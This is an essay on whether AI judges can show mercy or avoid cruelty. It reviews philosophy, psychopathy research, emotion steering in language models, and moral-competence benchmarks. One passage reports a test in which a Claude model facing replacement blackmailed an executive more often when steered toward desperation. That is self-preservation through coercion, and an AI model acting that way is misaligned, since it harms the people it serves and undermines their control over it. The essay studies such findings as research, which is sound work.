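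An obvious objection to robots with artificial emotions is that they deceive people. Coeckelbergh divides this into three complaints: that the robot means to deceive, that its emotions are unreal, and that it pretends to be a kind of thing it isn't. He answers the first by saying that present robots have no intentions, so the complaint is about their designers, and that nobody minds when filmmakers show small children a talking rabbit. On the second, he asks why it should matter that the emotions are artificial if people enjoy the exchange. He also doubts that human emotions express a true inner self. Even so, he advises designers who want people to trust their robots not to build ones that would make people feel deceived, at least until attitudes change.

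This defense works better for a companion robot than for a court. John wants a judge whose concern for him will affect her decision, not just a pleasant conversation. People who sound concerned often are, so a human judge's apparent concern is some evidence that she will act on it. But developers can train a machine to sound concerned regardless of what it decides, so it might sympathize with John at length and then give him the maximum sentence. How the machine decides matters most to John. Coeckelbergh could agree, since he asks for appropriate responses, and a lighter sentence delivered in a neutral voice might be the appropriate response to John's hunger.

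Seneca would prefer the neutral voice, since his wise man frees the captive without being upset. This seems to give only limited support to the case for merciful machines, because the wise man has been cold, hungry and hurt like anyone else, so he knows what the captive is going through. He has trained himself not to let distress overwhelm him. His example suggests that a judge doesn't have to suffer while she sentences John. It doesn't settle whether she must have suffered at some time in her life, which is the question for a machine that never has.

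### What psychopaths know

Psychopaths are a better test, because they can feel pain and pleasure but seem to lack much of the concern for others that most people have. They show little guilt or sympathy, and often harm others repeatedly. Most reason normally and know the rules. If a person needs to feel for others to understand cruelty, psychopaths should be bad at recognizing it.

Psychologists have often tested them with a task that Elliot Turiel developed for children in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes a version in which a child hears about someone who hits another child, or someone who wears pajamas to school. The experimenter asks whether this was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong in another school or country. By their fourth birthday,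 most children say that hitting is wrong even if the principal allows it, because it hurts. They think wearing pajamas is wrong only where there is a rule against it.

The distinction matters for understanding cruelty, because no official can make cruelty acceptable by permitting it. A jailer who thinks starving John is wrong only because the regulations forbid it does not understand why it is wrong.

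In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of the task to ten psychopathic and ten other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The offenders who weren't psychopaths drew the usual distinction between moral wrongs and breaches of convention. The psychopaths treated the two alike, but unexpectedly, they tended to say that breaches of convention would be wrong even with permission. Perhaps they wanted to look strict about every rule in the hope of being released.

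Some philosophers drew broad conclusions from this small study. Neil Levy argued that psychopaths think stealing from or hurting people is no more wrong than double-parking, and that there are grounds for excusing them entirely from moral responsibility. Véliz cites Levy's work when she argues that intelligence is not enough for moral agency.

Later studies make these conclusions doubtful. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) tested 109 prisoners in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* The prisoners had to say which of the two kinds of wrong each act was, so that it was harder to make a good impression by condemning everything. Their overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they classified the acts, but some components of those scores did, and so did IQ. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say psychopaths cannot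 know what is morally wrong.

Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) used moral dilemmas instead. They asked psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy volunteers whether it was permissible to harm someone for a greater good. All three groups were less willing to allow harm that involved physical contact, such as pushing a man to his death, than harm done at a distance. The psychopaths' pattern of answers was the same as everyone else's. The paper's title, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, goes a little beyond this result. The dilemmas measured what the offenders judged permissible, and the claim that psychopaths don't care rests on their diagnosis and past behavior.

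According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jana Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed studies of psychopaths that used Turiel's task and five other tests. They concluded in 2013 that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgments seem subtle, and that there may be none specific to morality. Nobody has established that Turiel's task identifies moral judgments, according to the same entry. In one study cited there, children stopped distinguishing moral from conventional wrongs when the two seemed equally serious.

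Véliz could say that psychopaths merely report what other people think is wrong. A psychopath could do this from memory for hitting and stealing. In an unfamiliar case, he would have to work out what other people would object to and why. If he can do that, he understands a good deal about cruelty, even if he feels nothing. The philosopher Victor Kumar holds that psychopaths grasp moral concepts only partly.

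These studies suggest that a person can know that an act is cruel while caring very little about the victim. They can't show whether a being that feels nothing could know it too, because psychopaths are sentient. Véliz points this out herself. She claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, so psychopaths who can feel but are not full moral agents are not a counterexample. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, which fits her view that people understand others' pain through their own.

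The result is hardly reassuring about machines, because a model could be very good at recognizing cruelty and still act cruelly. A torturer, after all, needs to know what hurts. Turiel's examples of hitting and pajamas would also be a poor test of a model, because they are common in writing about psychology and the model was probably trained on many discussions of them.

### Emotions inside language models

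Researchers can study a model's internals more directly than they can study a prisoner's mind. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, in a series of steps called layers. Some concepts correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers. Angry passages, for example, tend to shift the activations in a direction that neutral passages don't. In a technique called steering, researchers add that direction to the activations while the model is working and see what changes.

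Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, used steering to test whether emotions affect models' decisions the way they affect people's. To find a direction for anger, they compared the model's activations on short texts that people had labeled angry with its activations on texts labeled neutral. They then added this direction to the model's activations at two layers. For comparison, they also tried telling the model to act angry. Most of their main results come from Qwen3-4B, a small model that can reason in writing before it answers.

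One set of cases concerned blame and punishment. In one, Dave sells a used car that he knows has a hidden defect, and the buyer later pays $1,000 to repair it. Tak and colleagues asked the model to rate, on a five-point scale, how far it agreed that Dave should be blamed and that his punishment should be severe. Qwen3-4B recommended more severe punishment when they steered it towards anger. Experiments have found that anger has the same effect on people.

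Nothing about Dave had changed, so the extra severity was unjust. But the effect was inconsistent across models. When the researchers turned off the written reasoning, steering towards anger had a weaker effect on some models, had no effect on others, and made others more lenient.

The two methods also affected the reasoning differently. When the researchers told a model to be angry or afraid, it reasoned calmly about how an angry or frightened person would behave and then behaved that way, often to an extreme. When they steered it, the emotion showed in the reasoning itself. A larger version of Qwen3, steered towards fear, had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It wrote that it was shaking. It also lost track of the question and kept returning to the same thoughts before picking the $100.

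This looks like panic, but the match with human emotion is loose. Angry people tend to give less to welfare recipients, whereas steering Qwen3-4B towards anger made it give more. Tak and colleagues suggest that the direction they used for steering may combine anger at a person with outrage at an injustice, which would explain the result but would make "anger" only an approximate name for that direction.

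Anthropic's researchers studied a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then used its activations on those stories to find a direction for each emotion. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive responsible was having an affair. Steering the model towards desperation made it more likely to blackmail him, and steering it towards calm made it less likely. Moderate anger also increased blackmail, but with strong anger the model tended to reveal the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the affair as leverage. Anthropic says that none of this shows whether the model feels anything.

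Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for something closer to cruelty in *Persona Vectors*. They asked two small models the same questions under instructions to be evil, defined as wanting to harm people and make them suffer out of malice, and under instructions to be the opposite. For each model, they then subtracted the average activations under the second set of instructions from those under the first. Adding this difference to a model's activations made its answers malicious without any instruction to be evil. Subtracting it reduced the malice, though this could also make the model worse at other tasks. The researchers could also use the difference to flag training examples likely to make a model more malicious, which is useful whether or not anything in the model resembles hatred.

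Their method would probably miss indifference. A villain's speeches are full of malice, so the method has a pattern to find. But a jailer who forgets that John is ill says nothing about him, so the evidence of the jailer's indifference is in what he fails to do.

These experiments show that the representations affect what models do, but not that the models feel. A novelist writing an angry judge's remarks has to keep his anger in mind, and it will make the sentence he imposes harsher, but she doesn't have to be angry herself. Similarly, representing a speaker's anger helps a model predict what he will say. This explains why the model has a direction for anger and why adding it leads to harsher verdicts, whether or not the model feels anything. The explanation doesn't rule out feeling either, since a person's anger also has causes that scientists can describe without mentioning what it feels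 like.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a system's observable behavior and the capacities behind it are separate questions. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud. The frightened reasoning about $100 can easily prompt this reaction. Freire and colleagues don't say that every such impression is mistaken, but they ask for separate evidence about each capacity.

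### Evidence that could separate the views

Steering could help with part of the dispute. Suppose researchers suppressed every emotion direction they could find in a model and then asked it to choose John's sentence, anywhere from forty hours of community service to a year in prison. If it still judged the year to be cruel, and for the same reasons, that would support Anderson and Anderson's view that a machine can take suffering into account without emotions. If it lost its sense of proportion, that would give some support to Coeckelbergh's warning about robots that have rules but no emotional responses. The researchers would have to check that they hadn't just damaged the model's ability to reason. Neither result would show whether the model had felt anything before the suppression.

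Véliz's claim about knowledge can be tested if it implies that machines without feelings will make mistakes. They should be worst at judging kinds of suffering that people have rarely described, much as the patients who couldn't feel pain did worst when they couldn't see how the victim reacted. Researchers could ask people and models to rate the severity of unusual punishments, then compare the ratings with reports from those who had undergone them. If models were consistently less accurate than people given the same information, that would support her claim, though other gaps in their abilities might explain the result. If models did as well as people, she would have to give up the claim that recognizing cruelty requires feeling, but she could still say that models aren't responsible for what they do.

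Finding out whether a model is sentient is much harder. Véliz grants that she can't prove algorithms feel nothing, but she thinks the burden of proof is on those who say they do. She suggests that sentience may need a biological body, with a heart that beats faster in excitement. If so, conversation alone could not show that a model feels. Models' statements about themselves are weak evidence in any case, because models learn from text in which people often describe their feelings. A system trained on such text can reproduce the signs of feeling that an observer would look for, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the gaming problem.

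If today's models are not sentient, Véliz's conclusion about responsibility still holds, and people must answer for what the models decide. Anderson and Anderson's position is unaffected, because they require only correct decisions with acceptable reasons. Coeckelbergh's view also holds, as long as the appearance of emotion goes with suitable behavior. Seneca's wise man is a less useful comparison, because a machine without feelings lacks both distress and his experience of hardship.

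Such a machine could not be merciful if the concern that Tasioulas requires has to be felt. Perry's account still leaves the question open.

Whether a machine that feels nothing can be cruel depends on what cruelty means. It can't enjoy John's humiliation, so it can't be cruel in the sense that Barrozo traces to Aquinas. But it could still punish him far too harshly, and the sentence would be just as excessive as if a person had chosen it.

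## Whether models notice the facts that call for mercy or strictness

To avoid punishing John too harshly, a model has to notice the facts that affect what he deserves and whether he should get less than that. Its verdict alone is weak evidence that it noticed them. A model that chooses community service may have responded to his hunger, but it may also choose community service for every first offender, or favor whichever option is listed second.

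In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, describe three obstacles to showing that a model has moral competence. One, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any. John's case is especially open to this because it resembles Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, in which a man goes to prison for stealing bread for his sister's hungry children. A model has probably met many passages that deplore his sentence, and it could rework them into a moving paragraph about John.

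Haas and colleagues therefore want testers to write cases that models have never seen and that don't reward guessing the expected answer. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, mentions one in which artificial insemination complicates a father's relation to his own family. A model that judges by resemblance might condemn the family for incest, although nobody has committed it.

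Moral judgments also depend on many considerations that affect one another. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. John's hunger is a weaker excuse because he never went to the food bank, but that matters much less if the food bank was forty miles away and he had no car. To find out whether a model responds to the right facts, a tester has to vary them together, along with irrelevant ones such as the day of the theft.

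The last obstacle is moral pluralism. People in different cultures and professions disagree about punishment, and a model that serves all of them may answer from several incompatible standpoints. Asked about John, it might say one day that he deserves to be punished for what he did, and the next that punishment is justified only if it prevents further crime. Many people would accept either answer. Haas and colleagues think that a model with users all over the world should be able to use more than one set of moral commitments, so switching isn't a fault in itself. But a tester has to find out whether the model switched because the users' circumstances differed or did so arbitrarily. In a court, switching would be unjust even if each standpoint were reasonable, because John and another hungry thief would get sentences based on different theories.

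Models' answers can also depend on the form of the question. In one case Haas and colleagues cite, models gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to pick from a list or reply briefly in their own words. May thinks current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain that existing tests mostly check whether a model's verdicts match people's on carefully edited cases.

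### Readers who preferred the machine's advice

Some of the most widely reported evidence for moral expertise in models comes from readers' ratings. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) adapted Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its written answers from a person's. The researchers showed 299 American adults pairs of short moral evaluations, one by a person and one by GPT-4, without revealing the source. Readers rated GPT-4's evaluations as better on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When told that a computer had written one of each pair, readers identified which one more often than chance would predict, perhaps partly because GPT-4's answers were better.

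In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) used a higher standard, the advice of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They had GPT-4o answer 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, his *New York Times* advice column. About 900 Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

If people can't find fault with a model's advice and often prefer it, the advice is probably not absurd. But ratings measure only moral performance, because readers see the answer and not what it depended on. Readers may also reward a warm tone, clear structure or extra length. And people who write to an advice column have already chosen which facts to mention, so the model doesn't have to find them.

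### Hiding the facts that matter

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) test whether models can find the facts that call for mercy or strictness. They argue that people who write moral test cases make this task much easier. The writer keeps only facts that obviously matter, leaves out distractions such as the weather, uses words that already carry a judgment, and ends with a choice between two options. Readers also assume that anything a short story mentions is there for a reason. John's case has all of these features, including a word that carries a judgment, "steals".

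The study divides moral competence into five abilities:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a case
- judging how important each one is
- explaining why each one matters
- combining these reasons into a conclusion
- recognizing what further information would help

In the first experiment, six models answered questions about all five abilities for 12 cases from published research, and 22 members of the public did the same for three cases each. For each case, the researchers kept the public's best answer and each model's first answer. They then asked 590 other people to compare answers in pairs and say which was better on each ability.

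The researchers analyzed these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which scores each competitor from its wins and losses in paired comparisons. Here the public's answers score zero, and a competitor with score β should beat them with probability e^β / (1 + e^β). GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, a real but modest advantage that means it should win about 58% of the time.

The second experiment used 12 new, unpublished cases. The researchers started from everyday narratives and had GPT-4o remove the morally loaded language and bury the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. An independent moral philosopher picked the best 12. The models, professional philosophers and a new group of 22 laypeople answered them, and 586 people compared the results. The table lists every system that did significantly better or worse than the laypeople.

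| Ability | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet better | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 worse |
| Judging their importance | GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet better | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash worse |
| Explaining why they matter | GPT-4o better | None |
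| Reaching a conclusion | Llama 3.3 better | None |
| Recognizing missing information | DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash better | Gemini 1.5 Flash better |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed most between the published cases and the new ones. Its scores for identifying features imply that it would beat the laypeople about 53% of the time on the published cases but only about 41% on the new ones. Kilov and colleagues conclude that existing tests may greatly overestimate models' moral reasoning, because they don't require models to find the facts that matter.

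The study doesn't establish that irrelevant details caused the reversal. The new cases were also unfamiliar, whereas models may have seen the published ones in training. The new cases also lacked the loaded words that signal a moral issue. The two experiments used different judges too, most of whom lived in North America in the first and in Britain in the second. To isolate the effect of the details, the researchers would have had to test the same cases with and without them.

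The philosophers did no better than the laypeople on any of the five abilities, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps training in philosophy doesn't help with everyday dilemmas. Or perhaps the people comparing the answers couldn't recognize better reasoning, in which case their judgments of the models are less informative too. Like the readers in the studies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, they chose between finished texts, although their questions were more precise. Kilov and colleagues warn that differences in style may have influenced their choices.

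### Longer lists and steadier lists

Two papers from 2026 reach more optimistic conclusions. The philosopher Seth Lazar helped write both of them and the 2025 study, so the difference partly reflects a change in his views.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examines MoReBench, a test meant to evaluate how models reason about moral problems, and not just the conclusions they reach (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026). Philosophers wrote a list of criteria for each dilemma, such as considerations a good analysis should mention, and an AI judge checks whether a model's analysis meets them. Even leading models failed to meet many of the criteria.

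Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis might include, while the models wrote a single analysis, which can be sensible without covering everything. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to list criteria too, and had the AI judge compare these lists with the philosophers'. On 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89.0% of the philosophers' criteria, compared with 70.9% for its ordinary analyses. GPT-5.4's lists covered 88.0%, compared with 68.2% for its analyses.

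The models' lists also contained many points that the philosophers' lists lacked. Zhu and Lazar compared the lists from 11 models with the philosophers' on another 100 dilemmas, chosen to favor the philosophers. They counted 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only the philosophers had made. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke MoReBench's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

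Their complaint about the criteria seems fair. If the criteria for John's case required a particular charity, they would penalize an analysis that suggested equally good help from elsewhere. But the results for small models make it doubtful that list-writing is a good test of noticing. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' criteria in its lists but only 54.1% in its ordinary analyses. The lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model, covered 83.6%. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have the moral knowledge. Another explanation is that a long list of common concerns will match most of what a philosopher writes about almost any dilemma.

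Mercy often depends on someone raising a fact without being asked. A model will probably mention John's hunger if a reviewer asks it to list everything that could affect his sentence, but if she asks only what the sentence should be, the model has to raise his hunger on its own. The ordinary analyses are closer to this second situation, and the models did worse on them. Zhu and Lazar also didn't hide any facts, since MoReBench's dilemmas are carefully edited.

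In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) compared each case with and without added irrelevant material. They reason that a model with moral sensitivity should find the same relevant features in both versions. Checking this doesn't require anyone to decide which features are correct, so it avoids the cost of human judges and the circularity of having one model mark another's moral sensitivity.

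The researchers had GPT-5.4 write short moral cases and selected 1,000. Some versions of the cases began with a happy, sad or neutral story, others followed an unrelated conversation, and others included irrelevant details. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each version. The researchers used another model to convert each feature into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To compare two versions, they matched each feature from one with the most similar feature from the other, then averaged the similarities. Identical features would score 1, while a model's answers to two unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69 on average, depending on the model.

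The distractions usually changed how many features a model listed, but the average similarity between the lists with and without distractions ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, well above the level for unrelated cases. Scores for a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, sometimes fell to about the level for unrelated cases or below it, so the measure can detect at least severe failures. Kilov and colleagues conclude that the distractions changed the form of the lists more than their content.

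However, an average can hide an important omission. Suppose a model lists eight features of John's case, but leaves out his hunger after someone adds distractions. If the other seven each score 0.87 and the best match for hunger scores 0.60, the average is still about 0.84. By this measure the model's answer is stable, even though it now omits the fact that most calls for mercy. The researchers acknowledge that changes in the number of features might reflect moral differences that their measure is too coarse to detect. They also note that a model giving the same generic list every time would look perfectly stable.

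### Why the results differ

The 2025 and 2026 results can both be true, although Kilov and colleagues present their 2026 result as contrary to the earlier one. In 2025 people compared a model's list with a person's, while in 2026 a program compared it with the same model's earlier list. A model that always overlooks repentance would give consistent answers and still do worse than an attentive layperson. The 2026 paper relies on earlier research for its claim that models do well on cases without distractions, which its own method can't check.

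The models may account for some of the difference. The 2026 study used newer models, set to reason at length before answering, and the 2025 study tested none of them. They may well be better at ignoring distractions. But Zhu and Lazar's result came from the change of task, not from newer models, since some of the high scores in their study came from old and small ones.

In 2025 the researchers removed morally loaded words from the cases, whereas in 2026 they selected cases partly by how strongly their vocabulary signaled a moral concern, using a dictionary of such words. The distractions diluted this vocabulary but left the original case recognizable. A theft is easier to find among irrelevant details if the text says "steal" than if it says that John walked past the till with a bag under his coat.

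So the evidence doesn't show whether models improved or the test became easier. Researchers could find out by testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the 2026 procedure. If its lists also stayed steady, better models could not be the main explanation. Researchers could also test the newest models under the 2025 procedure, with people as judges and the loaded words removed.

Even then, the cases would be unlike a court file. The 2025 study was limited by design to everyday dilemmas between people and excluded legal questions. A tester interested in mercy could put John's last wage payment into forty pages of bank records, ask the model to sentence him, and check whether it mentions that the wages stopped. She could then delete the payment records and see whether the sentence changes.

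### Whether models rank moral wrongs consistently

Noticing the right facts isn't enough if a model weighs them differently each time. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, test for transitivity, a minimal kind of order. If one wrong is worse than another, and that one is worse than a third, the first must be worse than the third.

A model might judge refusing mercy to someone in desperate need worse than treating like cases differently, and treating like cases differently worse than breaking a promise. Transitivity then requires it to judge refusing mercy worse than breaking a promise. If it judges the reverse, no set of numbers can represent how bad it judges each wrong to be. For example, if refusing mercy scores 3 and unequal treatment scores 2, breaking a promise would have to score both below 2 and above 3. A judge with these preferences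 who had to choose among three sentences, each involving a different one of these wrongs, would always think another sentence was better than the one she chose.

AI models don't always give the same answer, so the researchers used three standards. The weak utility model requires a single ranking that the AI follows at least 50% of the time for every pair. The high certainty model raises this to 90%. The general random utility model allows several rankings, and the AI may use a different one each time, as a court might assign each case to one of several judges with settled but different views.

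An AI can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose it always calls refusing mercy worse than unequal treatment, and unequal treatment worse than breaking a promise, but is evenly split between refusing mercy and breaking a promise. It satisfies the weak utility model, because calling refusing mercy worse 50% of the time is enough. It fails the general random utility model, because any ranking that fits its first two answers makes refusing mercy worse than breaking a promise, so it should never call breaking a promise worse. If P(x over y) is the probability that the AI calls x worse than y, the general random utility model requires that P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) not exceed 1 for any three wrongs. Here it is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5.

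Wasson and colleagues tested five models on one-sentence descriptions of wrongs that violated seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Mercy isn't among them, though the two kinds of care come close. Each model compared the seven wrongs in all 21 possible pairs. The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model before it wrote anything.

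The choices satisfied the weak utility model in 36 of the 60 sets, the general random utility model in 13, and the high certainty model in 8. GPT-5.2 did best, with a consistent ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and a decisive one in 6. These results are better than random choice would produce, though they look poor. A model that tossed a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 tries.

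The effect of presentation order is more worrying. Of the 30 combinations of model and severity, 26 produced a different ranking, or different failures of transitivity, when the researchers swapped which wrong came first. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and as the second least bad in the other. Some of the rankings may therefore partly reflect a preference for the first or second option. People's moral judgments also shift with order, but the study doesn't compare the size of the shift in people and models.

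Averaging hid all this. When the researchers combined each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for three of them, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in their separate sets, just as a court's average sentence for theft may be one that no judge has ever imposed. A researcher who published only the average could therefore report a settled moral outlook that the model never showed in any one set of choices.

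One defense of the models is that the importance of mercy rightly varies from case to case, as particularists insist. This excuses a ranking that changes between severity levels, where the wrongs themselves differ, but not a cycle within one set or a change that comes only from swapping two sentences. A better defense is that the models had to answer without reasoning first, because the method can't measure their probabilities after they have deliberated. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more orderly.

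### The same case in different words

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, study actions instead of rankings. They propose four conditions that a model's decisions should meet whatever moral view it follows. Applied to John, they work like this:

- **Stability:** rewording his case without changing the facts doesn't change his sentence.
- **Monotonicity:** as one fact grows steadily more serious, such as the value of what he took, the model may become stricter or stay the same, but it doesn't swing back and forth.
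- **Decisiveness:** the model doesn't send him to jail in half of identical runs and release him in the other half.
- **Pareto viability:** if everyone affected prefers one option and the authorities permit it, the model chooses it.

The researchers tested nine models in three invented jobs. In the first, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In the second, the model can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already refused one because of her budget. In the third, a customer of a financial service asks how the company uses personal data, and the model can answer or just link to the privacy policy. For each job, the researchers wrote five wordings of the same facts at five levels of seriousness, and ran each combination 100 times.

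No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often they took the action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one job. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Doing well in one job didn't predict doing well in another. For example, on a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the privacy question.

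The models did better at responding to rising stakes, which a judge must do to match severity to the offense. Their responses swung back and forth substantially in only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the costlier plan 96% of the time when the extra fee was trivial and 2% of the time when it would take half the customer's monthly pension. GPT-5.4 became less willing to recommend it as the price rose, but more willing again at the highest price.

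Meeting the four conditions does not prove that a model is morally sensitive. On the chemical leak, several smaller models scored near the maximum by doing what the engineer asked, no matter how much harm was at stake. A program that gave every thief a month in jail would also be stable, monotonic and decisive. It could fail only Pareto viability, in the rare case where even the grocer and the prosecutor wanted John released. Libert and colleagues recognize that training models to score well might make them rigid. Three jobs are also a small sample, and each offered only a choice between acting and not acting.

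The researchers see their results as consistent with the 2025 finding that models fail to pick out relevant facts among irrelevant ones. The 2026 study of moral sensitivity suggests another explanation. Both that study and this one tested GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. In the moral sensitivity study, the models' lists of relevant features changed little when researchers added distractions, but in this one, rewording changed their decisions by up to 97, 86 and 55 points respectively. The cases and settings differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. But these models may notice the relevant facts fairly reliably and fail later, when they weigh them or turn them into an action. Such a model might mention John's hunger every time and still jail him in one wording and release him in another. Researchers could check by asking for both the relevant facts and the decision in every version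 of a case, and seeing which changes.

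## How severe or lenient models are in moral and medical cases

A model could give John the same sentence however his case was worded and still be too harsh or too lenient. To check for this, researchers mostly compare models' answers with people's answers to the same questions. People's answers are easy to collect but may also be wrong.

### Choosing between justice and mercy

The test that includes John's case is the most direct. For every dilemma, Yuan and colleagues asked each model which of two actions to take, and also whether the first action was better than the second. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the actions. They counted a preference only where a model chose the same action all four times, and they left nine of the 20 models out of this analysis because their answers agreed too seldom. Requiring the same choice each time removes choices that depend on wording,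 but it may also remove the hardest dilemmas, where justice and mercy are most evenly balanced.

The December 2024 paper contradicts itself on justice and mercy. Its results section reports that models chose mercy over justice 68.49% of the time, but its summary of findings gives the same percentage for justice over mercy. One of these must be a mistake, so the figure is not evidence that models lean either way.

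Even a corrected figure would be weak evidence about severity, because the study has no human answers for comparison and there is no reason to expect a good judge to choose mercy half the time. If most of the dilemmas involve people like John, who took something small out of need, a good judge might choose mercy in nearly all of them.

Other results hold whichever value the models preferred. When the researchers added good or bad consequences to the two actions, most models' choices varied more between justice and mercy than between any other pair of values. A model that had chosen community service for John might switch to prison after reading that the public could lose trust in the court. A judge should give such consequences some weight, since Seneca's aims of punishment all concern what happens afterwards. But the study doesn't show whether the models weighed them sensibly or just moved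 towards whichever action was described more attractively.

The models followed a stated priority much better than they followed examples. When the researchers wrote that the other value was more important, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reversed its original choice in 83.1% of cases and GPT-4o in 71.0%. When they instead showed examples that always favored the other value, the highest reversal rate was 44.1%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a single example, that model reversed its choice only 13.6% of the time. A court that wanted leniency from one of these models would have done better to ask for it than to attach a few lenient rulings. This isn't evidence against training models on cases, which uses far more examples and changes the model itself.

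It is also hard to say how severe such a model is, because one sentence could reverse most of its choices. Its severity depends partly on whoever writes its instructions. All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages describe only older models.

### Punishing an unfair split

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared models with adults by having both play an economic game as observers. Two players earn 30 points together, and one of them decides how to split the points. The observer, who has 10 points of his own, can accept the split or give up a set number of his points to reduce the divider's to zero. Neither the observer nor the other player gains any points from this. Each observer played 60 rounds, which combined six splits, from 15:15 to 20:10, with ten amounts the observer would have to give up, from 0 to 9 points.

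The study's 4,068 model "agents" come from only four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers tested 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and made 1,017 copies of each model. They told each copy to answer as one of these people, and gave it that person's age, gender and scores on five psychological questionnaires. The large number of agents therefore gives precise results for these four models but doesn't show how models in general behave. Another 142 adults took part in a follow-up, for a total of 1,159 human participants.

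All four models punished more often than people did. The odds that o3-mini would punish were about 12 times the human odds, and for DeepSeek-R1 they were about 45 times. Multiplying the odds by 12 would raise a 25% chance of punishment to 80%. People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models generally accepted an equal split, punished heavily at 16:14, and punished at a similar rate from there to 20:10.

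A player who proposes 16:14 takes one point more than an equal share and loses all 16 if punished. A player who proposes 20:10 takes five points more and loses 20. So the penalty rises by a quarter while the wrong becomes five times as large. The observer can't choose a smaller penalty, so anyone who thinks taking one extra point deserves a one-point fine has to pick between far too much and nothing. People were more inclined to pick nothing. Taking 16 points from someone over one looks cruel in the sense of excessive, since it's hard to think of a legitimate purpose that requires it. But the game shows only when the models punish, not how much they would have taken if they could have set the amount.

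The price of punishing also affected the models' decisions less than people's, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when the price rose. This is less obviously a fault, because a person who stops punishing when it becomes expensive is protecting his own interests. Those interests were tiny here, since the highest price was about one US cent. A judge doesn't pay for John's imprisonment out of her salary, and if she did, we wouldn't want his sentence to depend on it. But punishment also burdens other people, such as John's family and the taxpayer. The game leaves those burdens out, so it doesn't test whether they affect models' decisions.

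In the main version of the game, players also rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, and how strongly, after seeing the split and again after choosing. Both people and models punished less without these ratings. The ratings raised punishment more in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and by about the same amount in o3-mini as in people. To check whether any extra task would have the same effect, the researchers had some people solve a math problem on the same kind of grid instead. These people punished less than those who had rated their feelings.

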